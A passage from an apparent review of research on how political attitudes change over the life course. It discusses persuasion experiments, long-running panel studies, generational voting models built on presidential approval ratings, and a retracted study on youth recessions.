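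That may be true, but fitting a parabola can also create an upturn that isn't there. A parabola bends the same way throughout, so it can't fall steeply and then stay level. One fitted to the five percentages in the table reaches its lowest point when respondents are in their sixties and then rises, even though the oldest group was the least willing to change. Visser and Krosnick tested a more flexible curve, with an added cubic term, and it did not fit significantly better. But with few very old respondents, that test would have little power to distinguish a gentle rise from a flat line.

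Unreliable answers are another concern, since Krosnick and Alwin had found more of them among the oldest respondents. In the race experiment, a person who answered all four challenges at random would have a 94 per cent chance of agreeing to change at least once, well above the 73 per cent who did so in the whole sample. Careless answering could therefore look like openness to persuasion. It can't easily explain the result on global warming, because random answers would shrink the difference between the two groups. The global warming experiment is the best evidence for a late rise, but it is also the smallest of the three.

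In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (2009), Eaton, Visser and colleagues write that further studies with large representative samples also found that people become harder to persuade as they approach middle age and easier to persuade afterwards. Their own experiment, described below, found the same pattern in its sample as a whole.

### Why middle-aged people hold firm

To explain why resistance to persuasion changes with age, Visser and Krosnick looked for things that rise and fall with age and are known to strengthen attitudes. In national surveys from 1984 and 1996, people attached most importance to political issues at about 45 to 50, and less after about 65. They felt best informed at about 55 or a little earlier. Certainty also rose in early adulthood and then declined. These patterns fit the U-shaped curve, but the surveys did not test whether the same people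 resisted persuasion, so the link remains a conjecture.

One of those surveys also asked people how likely their opinions were to change. The likelihood they reported fell with age and did not rise again in old age. Better-educated people considered themselves more open to change, but they changed less in the experiments. People's sense of their own open-mindedness is therefore a poor guide to how they respond to an argument.

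The Bennington researchers thought that like-minded company kept the graduates' views stable. A rough test of social support in the race experiment produced no evidence for this. The share of respondents living alone rose from about 16 per cent among young adults to about half of those aged 75 and over, but people who lived alone were no more likely to change their minds. Living alone is a crude measure of social support, since people who live alone may often see politically sympathetic friends, and married couples may disagree about politics.

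Eaton and colleagues proposed that middle-aged people resist changing their attitudes partly because they hold positions of power. People expect a manager to be decisive, and someone who spends years in such a role may come to value decisiveness in general. The team first checked whether power peaks in middle age. Among 912 working adults in a 1991 survey, those around 50 reported the most authority on 14 questions about matters such as supervising and disciplining other employees. In census data on more than 800,000 adults, the share who were managers also rose into middle age and then fell.

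Eaton and colleagues also examined how people regard firmness. When interviewers asked 553 adults whether it was better to have definite opinions on many things or to remain neutral on most issues, middle-aged people were the most likely to favour definite opinions. To test whether power could cause this preference, the researchers gave 49 students a vocabulary task, in which some students' lists included words such as "boss" and "dominate". Of these students, 62.5 per cent (15 of 24) then favoured definite opinions, compared with 24 per cent (6 of 25) of the others. The experiment was very small, and reading words about power is very different from having it. Many results from word-priming studies of that period also failed to replicate in other laboratories.

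The most direct test was an online experiment with a national sample of 1,738 adults. The 1,449 who supported the death penalty or were neutral about it read a message against it and rated their support again. Overall, opinions changed least at about age 50. But Eaton and colleagues also analysed men and women separately and found the U-shaped curve only among men. Women's responses showed no relation to age.

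Among the men, those who spent all or most of their working time supervising others changed less, and controlling for this weakened the link between age and persuasion. Eaton and colleagues concluded that power explains part of men's resistance in middle age. Causation could also run the other way, since employers may promote men who already stick to their opinions. The women also had the most authority at work in middle age, but it did not predict how much they changed. Eaton and colleagues suggest that people expect even women in charge to be accommodating, or that caring for a family conflicts with the demands of a powerful job. They had not expected the difference between men and women, and acknowledge that it may be specific to this sample or issue.

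If this account is right for men, a man's resistance to change depends more on his current position than on how long ago he was young. A 28-year-old supervisor should be harder to persuade than a 50-year-old man with no authority over anyone, and the supervisor should become easier to persuade if he later loses his job. The impressionable years hypothesis gives no reason to expect that reversal.

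## Panels that follow adults for years or decades

The election panels covered four years at most, too short to show whether the opinions a person holds at 26 last until 50. A few researchers have gone back to the same people over several decades, and household surveys in several countries have followed the same adults with the same questions year after year. These studies give a better idea of how much people change after youth and whether the changes last.

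### The high-school class of 1965

In the spring of 1965, interviewers questioned a national sample of 1,669 American high-school seniors and their parents. They interviewed the former pupils again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, when most were about 26, 35 and 50. In *The Persistence of the Past*, Jennings and Stoker (2001) analysed the 935 who took part all four times. Those who dropped out had differed only modestly from the rest in 1965, so their absence should not distort the results much.

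Jennings and Stoker calculated how well people's answers at one interview predicted their answers at the next. Seven measures were available in all four interviews, including party identification, political trust and views on prayer in schools. The correlations were much higher between ages 26 and 35 than between 18 and 26, and they stayed high between 35 and 50. The class changed most before 26 and held fairly steady afterwards, which is close to what the impressionable years hypothesis predicts.

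The steady stretch is hard to interpret because the last interval lasted fifteen years and the one before it only nine. For party identification, the correlation between ages 26 and 35 was .65. If it was still .65 between 35 and 50, then on the constant-loss assumption used for Bennington, the yearly correlation would have risen from about .95 to about .97. People's attitudes would still have been becoming more stable in their forties, as the increasing persistence hypothesis predicts. But perhaps real attitudes had stopped changing, and random error alone kept the correlation below 1. Jennings and Stoker did not correct for error, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

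They also compared people who had been politically active between 18 and 26 with those who had not, using a count of nine activities such as attending rallies, protesting and writing to newspapers. The active half changed more at first. Their party identification at 18 and at 26 correlated at .44, compared with .55 among the less active. Over the next nine years the correlation was .65 in both groups, and on most other issues the active group became the more stable one. The correlations between the active group's opinions at 26 and their party and ideology at 50 were also usually 50 to 100 per cent higher than in the less active group.

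This fits Sears's claim that youth makes people changeable only under strong pressure. The class of 1965 came of age during the Vietnam War and the civil rights movement, and the Watergate scandal broke soon after, but many of its members took little part in politics. However, people chose whether to be active, and those who cared most about politics at 20 probably still cared at 40. That interest could have kept their opinions stable whatever had happened to them in youth.

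Opinions on the women's movement and on legalising marijuana were far more stable among the former pupils between the ages of 35 and 50 than among their parents between about 54 and 63, even though the parents had less time to change. On most other questions the two generations were about equally stable. Jennings and Stoker point out that both issues were new when the former pupils entered politics, while the parents had to fit them into opinions they had formed long before. If that explains the difference, older people's attitudes can be quite unsettled on issues that did not exist when they were young.

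Older people also responded to these new issues, but less than younger people did. Jennings and Stoker used national election surveys, which interviewed different people each time, to measure how closely party identification was linked to support for government help to minorities. Among Americans born from 1944 to 1950, the coefficient linking the two rose from .08 in 1972 to .45 in 1996. Among those born from 1904 to 1932, it rose from .14 to .33, about half as much.

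Peterson, Smith and Hibbing (2020) used the same class to test the common belief that people grow more conservative with age. They found that its members' political attitudes were very stable over the decades, but that liberals became conservative more often than conservatives became liberal. One class is not enough to show whether age or the times caused these shifts, because its members reached middle age during a period that included all of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

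Sears and Funk (1999) traced the political leanings of 1,272 people from about age 30 to retirement and found that these leanings largely persisted. The subjects were hardly typical, since they came from the Terman study, which the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s with children who had scored exceptionally high on intelligence tests. The political record also begins at about 30, after the impressionable years would have ended, so it cannot show whether the same people had been easier to change at 20.

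### Settled dispositions and active updating

A person who gives different answers in two interviews may have changed for good or only for the day. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test that uses a third interview to tell these apart. It compares two models of how people arrive at an answer:

- active updating: answer now = previous answer + anything new
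- settled dispositions: answer now = fixed personal baseline + passing influences

In the active updating model, a new experience moves the starting point for all later answers. In the settled dispositions model, its effect is gone by the next interview and the person returns to their baseline. Answers can vary a lot in both models.

Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 2 out of 10 in the first interview and 8 in the second. If she updates, the best guess for the third interview is 8, and the earlier 2 adds no information. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good readings of her baseline, so the best guess is their average, 5. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

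expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here φ divides the weight between the two earlier answers. It equals 1 if only the second answer matters, as under perfect updating, and .5 if both matter equally, as with settled dispositions. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if their answers contain little random variation. α is a constant that accounts for any shift across the whole population. With α at 0, β at 1 and φ at .62, the prediction for the woman is .62 × 8 + .38 × 2, or about 5.7, which is much closer to the 5 predicted by settled dispositions than to the 8 predicted by perfect updating.

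Kiley and Vaisey found a φ of .62 for a question on whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled dispositions, about half, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the 18 extra people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

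The true number could be about twice that. This assumes that *x* people really changed their minds and kept their new view, and that half of the other 257 − *x* repeated their new answer by chance. Then *x* must be 37 for the total to be 147. That is only 1.6 per cent of the sample, even though this question showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey followed three panels, interviewing each three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, equal weights fitted the data best, so there was no evidence of updating. Most of the φ values lay between .5 and .6. Using the same counting method as for the abortion question, they found lasting change in less than 1 per cent of the sample for most questions, and never in more than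 5 per cent.

Some of the exceptions are easy to explain. Confidence in the leadership of the federal executive had the highest φ, but the president changed during the study, so people were judging someone new. Going to church or to a bar creates friendships that keep the habit going. All six questions on gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Views on marijuana showed little lasting change, although public opinion on it was shifting too, which suggests that generational replacement accounted for more of the shift there.

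Party identification showed more updating than any other political question, and at every age. People's sense of being liberal or conservative showed no updating after age 30. Kiley and Vaisey infer that adults change their party to fit their ideology more than the reverse. For the impressionable years hypothesis, this means that a person's outlook can be settled while their party loyalty is still open to change.

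Vaisey and Kiley followed up in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), using statistical models that had to fit all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 questions. A settled model fitted best in 71 per cent of these and an updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, which correctly detected that a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. The follow-up confirms that the original result did not depend on one statistical technique, but it adds no new respondents.

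### Whether noisy answers hide real change

Careless answers make updating harder to detect. An error in the second answer makes it a worse predictor of the third, so the first answer regains some predictive value. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that this pulls φ towards .5.

The estimates from the election panels show roughly how strong the pull could be. Suppose that every adult updates and nobody has a baseline to return to, with a stability of .92 between interviews and a reliability of .55. Neighbouring answers would then correlate at about .51, and the first and third at about .47. Putting these correlations into Kiley and Vaisey's equation gives a φ of about .56, within the range where most of their estimates fall. A gap as small as .04 between correlations is also easy to miss in a small sample, and the abortion question averaged only about 750 respondents per panel.

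A low φ is therefore weak evidence by itself. However, if noise were hiding a lot of updating, φ should rise when the measure improves. In the same invented example, raising reliability from .55 to .80 would lift φ to about .64. Kiley and Vaisey had in effect run this check by combining related questions, such as those on abortion, into scales. Answers were more consistent on the scales than on single questions, as expected, but φ did not rise. Across all the questions, φ was also only weakly related to other researchers' reliability estimates. These results make settled dispositions the better explanation for many of these attitudes.

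The original equation also cannot detect a change that everyone shares. If every American had moved one point to the left between interviews, α would have absorbed the whole shift. The follow-up partly addresses this problem, because a very simple model with no updating and no change in the average answer fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably. But four years is short enough that a slow drift could easily go undetected.

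### Life events and slow drift

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, tested whether adults' attitudes, values and similar traits drift slowly. He used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. Some of the panels lasted more than thirty years. His model gave each person their own starting level and steady rate of change, so one person could become more religious over time while another became less so.

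Lersch's model was the best fit for 297 of the 428 measures, settled dispositions for 112, and active updating for none. He concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on their earlier experiences. He also found that these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, averaging about .07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who started at the 50th percentile and changed at that rate in one direction for fifty years would end up at about the 64th.

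Lersch attributes the drift to new roles and surroundings, but his model tracks change with age and does not isolate particular events. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, examined six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. He used 40 measures of political opinion from four panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

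His method compares how much people change around an event with how much similar people who have not been through it change over the same years. This separates the event's effect from shifts across the whole country. If new parents move .04 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1 and comparable childless people move .03, the estimated effect of parenthood is .01. The median size of the 240 effects he estimated was also .01. Forty-three were statistically different from zero, more than the 12 expected by chance, but their median size was only .03.

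People's opinions still changed. Keskintürk fitted a line to each person's answers and found a median movement of .14 on the same scale, with about a third of people moving by more than .25. Some of that movement is noise. The rest must either have causes other than these six events or come from the events pushing people in different directions. If marriage made half of a group more conservative and the other half more liberal, the average effect would be zero even though everyone had changed. Keskintürk notes that his design cannot rule this out.

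Starting work was the main exception. It shifted views on immigration by .08 to .10 and lowered trust in other people. Among people who found their first job unusually young, before about 21, trust shifted by .23 and views on trade unions by .20, while those who started late showed no such pattern. Starting work thus appears to have had more effect at 19 than at 27, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. But early and late starters also differ in education and family background, which could explain the result, and for this comparison Keskintürk could match them only on sex.

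### How much adult change matters

Kiley later argued that he and Lersch had measured the wrong thing by sorting survey questions into "change" and "no change". With enough respondents and enough years, almost any question will show that somebody changed, so the sorting mostly reflects how sensitive the survey is. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a 2023 preprint by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, instead estimates how much change there is. Keskintürk and Vaisey were among those colleagues, so much of the recent evidence for stability comes from one group of collaborators, though they used Lersch's model and data alongside their own.

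They divided the variation in answers to each question into stable differences between people, lasting change within people during the panel, and everything else, such as errors and passing moods. They then left out the errors and moods and worked out:

share due to adult change = lasting change ÷ (lasting change + stable differences)

In a typical case, stable differences make up 60 per cent of the variation in answers, lasting change during adulthood 6 per cent and noise the remaining 34. Lasting change is then 6 ÷ 66, or about 9 per cent, of the variation that is not noise. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, the median share was 9.4 per cent, half of the questions fell between 5.3 and 13.9 per cent, and the highest reached 26 per cent. The share was largest for questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and particular leaders or parties, and close to zero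 for many questions on civil liberties, abortion and trust in other people.

Measuring the amount also shows differences that the earlier method missed. Kiley and Vaisey had found updating in Americans' confidence in both the press and religious leaders, but adult change accounts for 16 per cent of the lasting differences in confidence in the press and only 5 per cent of those in confidence in religious leaders. On over 80 per cent of the American questions, adult change accounted for a larger share among people without a college degree than among graduates. On whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, the share was almost four times as large for those without a degree. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views, so that later experience affects them less. They add that college itself may not be the cause, because graduates also differ from other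 people in age, class and other ways.

The 9.4 per cent is not the share of a person's outlook that forms in adulthood, because the "stable differences" include everything that happened before the first interview. If a man joins a panel at 60, a conversion at 45 counts toward his stable baseline. The share also tends to grow when researchers follow the same question for longer. A change that later reverses counts as noise, even if it lasted for years.

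### The age at which attitudes settled

Stability in adulthood does not show when an attitude formed. The General Social Survey interviews nobody under 18, so its data look the same whether an attitude formed at 10 or at 17. Kiley and Vaisey think most people had settled their views on gender, race and family by 18. If they are right, those attitudes fit the early persistence hypothesis better than the traditional impressionable years hypothesis, in which the impressionable period starts at 17.

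Their own comparison of age groups gives only limited support to the traditional form. Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, 22 showed consistent age differences in updating, and on 14 of these, younger people updated more. For a few, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether a doctor should let a terminally ill patient die, evidence of updating disappeared after 30, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. For others, such as how much the government should spend on health care, the evidence weakened but did not disappear, which fits increasing persistence.

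On the remaining eight questions, older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their grown-up children, which many people have no reason to consider at 20. None of the standard hypotheses predicts this, since they assume that age affects openness in general rather than on particular subjects. The other 86 questions showed no consistent age difference, although a small one would be hard to detect when so few people change.

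The class of 1965 is more informative because its interviews began at 18 and recorded the unsettled years as they happened. Even so, the figures measure stability rather than susceptibility to change, and Edelmann and colleagues say they cannot tell whether adults change so little because they are exposed to few new influences or because they resist them. Researchers would need to interview the same children repeatedly through adolescence to find out when attitudes first form, and Kiley and Vaisey note that few surveys do this.

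## Presidents and political events: how voting generations form

Long-running panel studies show that most adults' attitudes change little, but they can't show whether adults resist new influences or simply meet few of them. Researchers can investigate this by studying an event so prominent that hardly anyone could miss it. If twenty-year-olds change their minds more than sixty-year-olds after hearing the same news, a difference in exposure is unlikely to explain it. Political scientists have tried this with single scandals and with the whole run of American presidents since the 1930s.

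### Watergate as a shared exposure

Dinas (2013), in *Opening "Openness to Change"*, studied the Watergate scandal, which began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in 1972 and led President Richard Nixon to resign in 1974. He wanted to separate young adults' greater exposure to new influences from their susceptibility, which he described as the weight they give to new information. Youth would be special in itself only if young adults gave new information more weight than older adults do.

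Dinas reasoned that people of every age had received the news about Watergate, so an age difference in its effect should reflect how much weight they gave it. He found that young adults were more susceptible, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts, but only in one of the two forms of behaviour he considered. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *The Impressionable Years*, Dinas (2010) tested three prominent political events and found that they affected young adults much more than older groups. He also found, using a natural experiment, that casting a vote strengthened people's existing preferences only when they were young.

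Exposure to Watergate varied even among people who had heard of it, since some followed the scandal for months and others caught the headlines. The age difference could also be explained by what political scientists call a running tally, in which people judge a party by averaging everything they have seen of it, with every year counting equally. One terrible year is a twentieth of a twenty-year-old's record and a sixtieth of a sixty-year-old's, so it would move the younger person three times as far. Openness to change would decline gradually, much as in the increasing persistence hypothesis, and youth would have no special importance. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to estimate how much events count at every age and whether their effects last for decades.

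### A running total of presidential approval

Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, analyzed 215,693 survey responses from the presidential election years 1960 to 2016. Among white voters in 2012, support for the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, rose with age until about 45, fell until 60, and then rose again. Other elections produced different but equally irregular curves. When the researchers plotted the 2000 to 2016 elections by birth year instead of age, the curves lined up. Republican support peaked among people born around 1941 and 1968 and dipped among those born around 1952.

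In their model, a voter's leaning is a running total of the political climate of every year the voter has lived through:

generational lean at age *a* = Ω × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₐ*x*ₐ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the national climate in the year the voter was *i* years old, *w*ᵢ is the weight of events at that age, and Ω is a scale that differs between non-Southern whites, Southern whites and minorities. The climate is calculated from polls by Gallup, which has asked Americans since 1937 whether they approve of the president. Under a Republican president, *x* is the approval rating minus 50. Under a Democrat the sign is reversed, so an unpopular Democrat also gives a positive value, which favours Republicans. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, averaged 71 per cent in 1960, which gives +21, and the Democrat John F. Kennedy averaged 88 per cent in 1961, which gives −38.

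The model adds the lean to terms that adjust for the voter's age and sex, the election and the organisation that ran the survey. The sum predicts the log-odds of voting Republican, where 0 means an even chance. The team avoided the age-period-cohort problem because approval ratings come from outside the voting data, so they did not have to estimate a separate effect for every birth year.

An invented country shows how the total works. A Republican president with 60 per cent approval serves for eleven years, followed by an equally popular Democrat for eleven and another equally popular Republican for eleven. For simplicity, each year has a weight of 0 before age 14, 3 from 14 to 24, and 1 after that. The older cohort turns 14 when the first president takes office, and the younger cohort turns 14 when the second does.

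| Years | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11, popular Republican | aged 14–24: +330 | aged 3–13: 0 |
| 12–22, popular Democrat | aged 25–35: −110 | aged 14–24: −330 |
| 23–33, popular Republican | aged 36–46: +110 | aged 25–35: +110 |
| Total | +330 | −220 |

If each point adds 0.001 to the log-odds and nothing else affects the vote, 58 per cent of the older cohort and 45 per cent of the younger now vote Republican. The last eleven years moved both cohorts equally, so the gap that opened in their youth remains. The younger cohort has lived under popular Republicans for 22 of its 35 years and still leans Democratic. It would need another 22 such years, until age 57, to return to zero.

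### The estimated age curve

The estimated weights were near zero in infancy, rose through childhood, peaked between about 14 and 24, and then declined. An event at around 18 counted nearly three times as much as one later in life. Ghitza and colleagues conclude that a generation's preferred party is almost fixed by 40, although the weights do not fall to zero until about 60.

The peak comes at roughly the age the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. The long decline afterwards looks more like increasing persistence, but the method makes it hard to tell a gradual decline from a sudden drop. The team built the model on the assumption that neighbouring ages have similar weights, which limits random jumps in the curve but would also tend to smooth out a sharp fall at 25. The uncertainty ranges they report for the weights do not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.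 The weights for old age also depend on few cohorts. The analysis left out everyone born before 1937, because the approval ratings do not cover their whole lives, and only people born by 1956 had turned 60 by 2016.

The team describes five generations of white voters, each with a birth year in which its partisan preference was strongest:

| Generation | Typical birth year | Lean | Formative experience |
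|---|---|---|---|
| New Deal Democrats | 1929 | Democratic | Franklin Roosevelt's popularity in the Depression and war |
| Eisenhower Republicans | 1941 | Republican | Harry Truman's unpopularity, then Eisenhower |
| 1960s Liberals | 1952 | Democratic | Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson |
| Reagan Conservatives | 1968 | Republican | Jimmy Carter's troubles, then Ronald Reagan and the elder George Bush |
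| Millennials | 1985 | Democratic | Bill Clinton, then the unpopular younger George Bush |

White voters born in 1952 were consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to support Democrats for president than those born in 1968. The New Deal Democrats were born too early to be in the fitted data, so their entry extrapolates from the model's results for the other generations.

The 1960s Liberals fit the age curve least well, because most of their move towards the Democrats came between about 9 and 14, before the weights peak. In the model, this happens because the ratings were so extreme, with Johnson starting at 97 per cent approval. After 1968, some 25 years of events that mostly favoured Republicans largely cancelled out this Democratic lean. A strong impression from youth can therefore fade if later events favour the other side for long enough.

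### How much of the voting the model explains

According to the article's text, the model accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in voting, though a caption gives 91. Both figures refer to differences between groups of voters, such as white women of a certain age in a certain election, so they do not mean that the model could predict an individual's vote that well.

Most of the 81 per cent has little to do with generations. A simpler model that knows only the election and the voter's race and region already explains 74 per cent, because these groups vote so differently from one another. The comparison within groups is more informative:

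| Group | Simpler model | Generational model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Southern whites | 29% | 59% |
| Southern whites | 26% | 38% |
| Minorities | 32% | 43% |

The generational effect was more than twice as large for white voters as for minority voters. Ghitza and colleagues speculate that Black voters support Democrats so consistently that generations hardly differ, and that many Hispanic and Asian immigrants spent their youth in another country.

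One of their results does not fit the hypothesis well. If young people are more susceptible, the short-term swings in each election should also be larger among them. For Southern whites and minorities, the best estimate was no difference between an 18-year-old and a 70-year-old. For other whites, the swing might be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent larger among the young. That is much less than the nearly threefold difference between ages in the lasting effect of events. Perhaps a campaign sways everyone for a few months but has a lasting effect only on the young, though the model does not test that.

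### Bartels and Jackman's different curve

An earlier model gives a rather different picture of the twenties. Bartels and Jackman (2013), in *A Generational Model of Political Learning*, studied party identification among 29,008 white Americans outside the South, interviewed between 1952 and 2008. They did not use approval ratings. They estimated the political push of each two-year period from the same surveys as the age weights, and did not require neighbouring ages to have similar weights. An average weight is 1:

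| Age at the time of the event | Average weight |
|---|---|
| 7–17 | 1.42 |
| 19–29 | 0.76 |
| 33–43 | 1.39 |
| The 15 oldest age groups | about 0.84 |

Both models give a high weight to the mid-teens. The early twenties are part of the peak in one model but part of the trough in Bartels and Jackman's. Bartels and Jackman also find a second sensitive period in early middle age, which no version of the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. They suggest that new jobs, homes and marriages distract people from politics in their twenties. If so, the low weight reflects how closely people follow politics at that age and is little evidence of how easily their views change.

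The two sets of weights measure slightly different things. Ghitza and colleagues add events up, so an event's weight is also the amount by which it moves the voter. Bartels and Jackman take a weighted average, so an event's effect also depends on how much weight the voter has already accumulated. A typical person in their data had accumulated about twice as much weight by 38 as by 18, which roughly cancels the higher weight of a new event at 38. Under their averaging, the same event would shift a 24-year-old and a 38-year-old by about the same amount.

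Their evidence that early experience persists is stronger than their evidence for any particular sensitive age. They calculate that for a 65-year-old in 1972, the events of Roosevelt's presidency counted almost 30 per cent more than those of the ten years before 1972, which included the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. They doubt that people consciously keep track of events for so long. More plausibly, an early loyalty affects how a person sees later presidents, as Mannheim thought. A high weight for adolescence would then also reflect how that loyalty shaped people's interpretation of later events.

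Ghitza and colleagues object that Bartels and Jackman's study had too little data, so its weights swing between positive and negative and almost none can be distinguished from zero. The 2013 manuscript allowed only positive weights, so the complaint about negative ones does not apply to it, but its ranges of uncertainty are wide. Bartels and Jackman had already argued that several high or low values in a row are unlikely to be chance. They also concede that a simple average of all the events in a person's life would describe most 50- or 60-year-olds fairly well. Ghitza and colleagues' study deserves more trust on the early twenties because it has over seven times as many responses and measures the political climate separately. However, voting for a president is different from identifying with a party, and the sensitive ages for each may differ.

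### Reading childhood from adult votes

Neither team interviewed children. A 45-year-old in the 2012 survey was 14 in 1981, when Reagan's approval averaged 66 per cent, and the model's weight for age 14 is the value that best fits how such people voted 31 years later. This is a reasonable inference from group averages, but different histories could produce the same average. The 14-year-olds may have reacted to Reagan themselves or absorbed their parents' reactions. They may also have spent the next three decades among like-minded people their own age, as the Bennington graduates did with friends they chose. The model would include all of these effects in the weight for age 14.

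White people born around 1968, part of the Reagan generation, still stood out as Republican voters in every election from 2000 to 2016, when they were 48. Cook's *How Impressionable Were the Younger Reagan Cohorts?* used the national election surveys to compare Americans under 30 during Reagan's presidency with those under 30 during Carter's. Reagan's years had an especially large effect on young people's party identification, on whether they called themselves conservative and on their approval of Reagan, but most of their opinions on specific policies did not shift in this way. A generation can apparently adopt a party without adopting many of its policies, so its later voting record is weak evidence about its values.

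### Young voters from Obama to Trump's second term

Ghitza and colleagues use their model to explain a shift among white voters aged 18 to 29, 55 per cent of whom chose Barack Obama in 2008, while 54 per cent chose Romney in 2012. They explain that the newer voters had grown up when Obama's ratings were mediocre and remembered less of George W. Bush, who had been unpopular. But new voters cannot account for the whole change, because about two thirds of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2012 had already been old enough to vote in 2008. If Obama had kept 55 per cent of that group, his share among the newcomers would have had to be about 28 per cent to bring his overall share down to 46 per cent. More likely, many young people who had voted for Obama changed their minds, and 2008 had been an unusually good year for Democrats in nearly every cohort.

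Before the 2020 election, the same team applied the model to voters who were not in its original data. In *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election*, Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman (2020) estimated that Donald Trump's first term had made Generation Z more Democratic, but that it leaned only slightly Democratic compared with earlier generations. Polls seemed to show stronger support for Democrats among young people than the model did. They wrote that either constant news had weakened the lasting effect of events or approval ratings no longer captured what young people were experiencing.

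To illustrate the second possibility, if 44 per cent of all adults approve of a Republican president but only 30 per cent of people under 25 do, the model enters −6 for the young when their own view would give −20. This mattered less in Eisenhower's time, when most people of every age approved of the president, but in a polarised country the national average may reflect the views of very few people.

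Young people were more likely to vote for Trump in 2024 than in his earlier campaigns, according to *Two-Thirds of Youth Have Shifted their Political Views in Recent Years* (Burnham, Maskara and colleagues, 2026). This is roughly what the model predicts, since Joe Biden's approval was below 50 per cent for most of his term, when these voters were at their most impressionable. But by early 2026 the shift seemed to have reversed. Of 5,549 Americans aged 18 to 29 surveyed in January and February, 28 per cent said their views had moved left in recent years and 15 per cent that they had moved right. A third reported little change.

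Quick reversals like this are compatible with young people being easily influenced, but they don't yet show how long views formed in youth last. The survey had no older group, so it can't show whether people over 30 changed less. It also relied on people's memory of their own past views and included many who do not vote, so it does not contradict the 2024 result.

The differences between men and women are harder to fit into the model. Among young women, 31 per cent said they had moved left and 9 per cent said they had moved right, while among young men 22 per cent said left and 21 per cent said right. Ghitza and colleagues allow the gap between the sexes to change over time, but only by the same amount at every age, so their model can't represent a gap that opens mainly among the young. Mannheim's theory allows for such a gap, because he expected people who were young together to form opposed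 camps in response to the same events.

### The white South changes party

For generations, white Southerners voted so reliably Democratic that people spoke of the Solid South. Many turned against the party when its national leaders backed the civil rights movement. In *The End of the Solidly Democratic South* (2011), Osborne, Sears and Valentino apply the impressionable-years hypothesis to white Southerners' move to the Republican Party. They argue that younger people accounted for most of the shift, while older white Southerners largely kept the party they had grown up with. Republicans became dominant as the older generation died.

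An electorate changes slowly when it changes only by new voters replacing old ones. Suppose an electorate has equal numbers of voters at each age from 18 to 77, and that 20 per cent of existing voters are Republican, compared with 60 per cent of each year's new voters. One sixtieth of the electorate is replaced each year, which raises the Republican share by two thirds of a percentage point. The share takes thirty years to rise from 20 to 40 per cent. A much faster rise would require older people to change as well.

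Ghitza and colleagues estimate that Southern whites became steadily more Republican over fifty years, with election swings of about the same size among young and old, which seems to suggest that older voters changed too. Their results and those of Osborne, Sears and Valentino may rest on different measures, since a lifelong Democrat can vote for a Republican president and still call himself a Democrat. Approval ratings are also a bad guide to the South in this period. In the model, Johnson's popularity in 1964 pushes everyone towards the Democrats, including a white teenager in Mississippi whose family hated him for signing the Civil Rights Act. Because the model distinguishes cohorts only by the approval ratings they lived through, it has to treat much of any other difference between young and old Southerners as a shift that affected all ages. Its steady Southern trend could therefore include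 a good deal of the generational replacement that Osborne, Sears and Valentino describe.

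## Recessions, job loss and immigration met when young

The voting models use a single national approval rating, so they give everyone of the same age the same political history. Economic conditions and immigration, however, vary from place to place. Two Americans born in 1965 grew up under the same presidents and heard the same news, but one may have lived through a deep local recession at 20 while the other did not. If they hold different opinions about the poor at 45, neither their age nor the national mood can explain the difference.

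### Regional recessions and a retracted study

The best-known attempt to use such differences is *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2009). The Review of Economic Studies published a version in 2014 and retracted it in January 2023. According to the retraction notice, nobody can replicate the findings, probably because of an inadvertent coding error, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support them. The original code and data are no longer available. The numbers below are the two economists' claims in the working paper, not established findings.

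Giuliano and Spilimbergo mainly used the General Social Survey, which records the region where each respondent lived at 16. They checked whether real income per head in that region had fallen by more than 3.4 per cent in any year when the respondent was 18 to 25. A lower threshold would have done little to distinguish respondents, because 80 per cent had seen income fall in at least one year at that age. Among Americans born between 1960 and 1970, about 90 per cent of those from the Pacific region had lived through such a recession as young adults, while none of those from New England had. The analysis compared people of the same age interviewed in the same year, and adjusted for lasting differences between regions.

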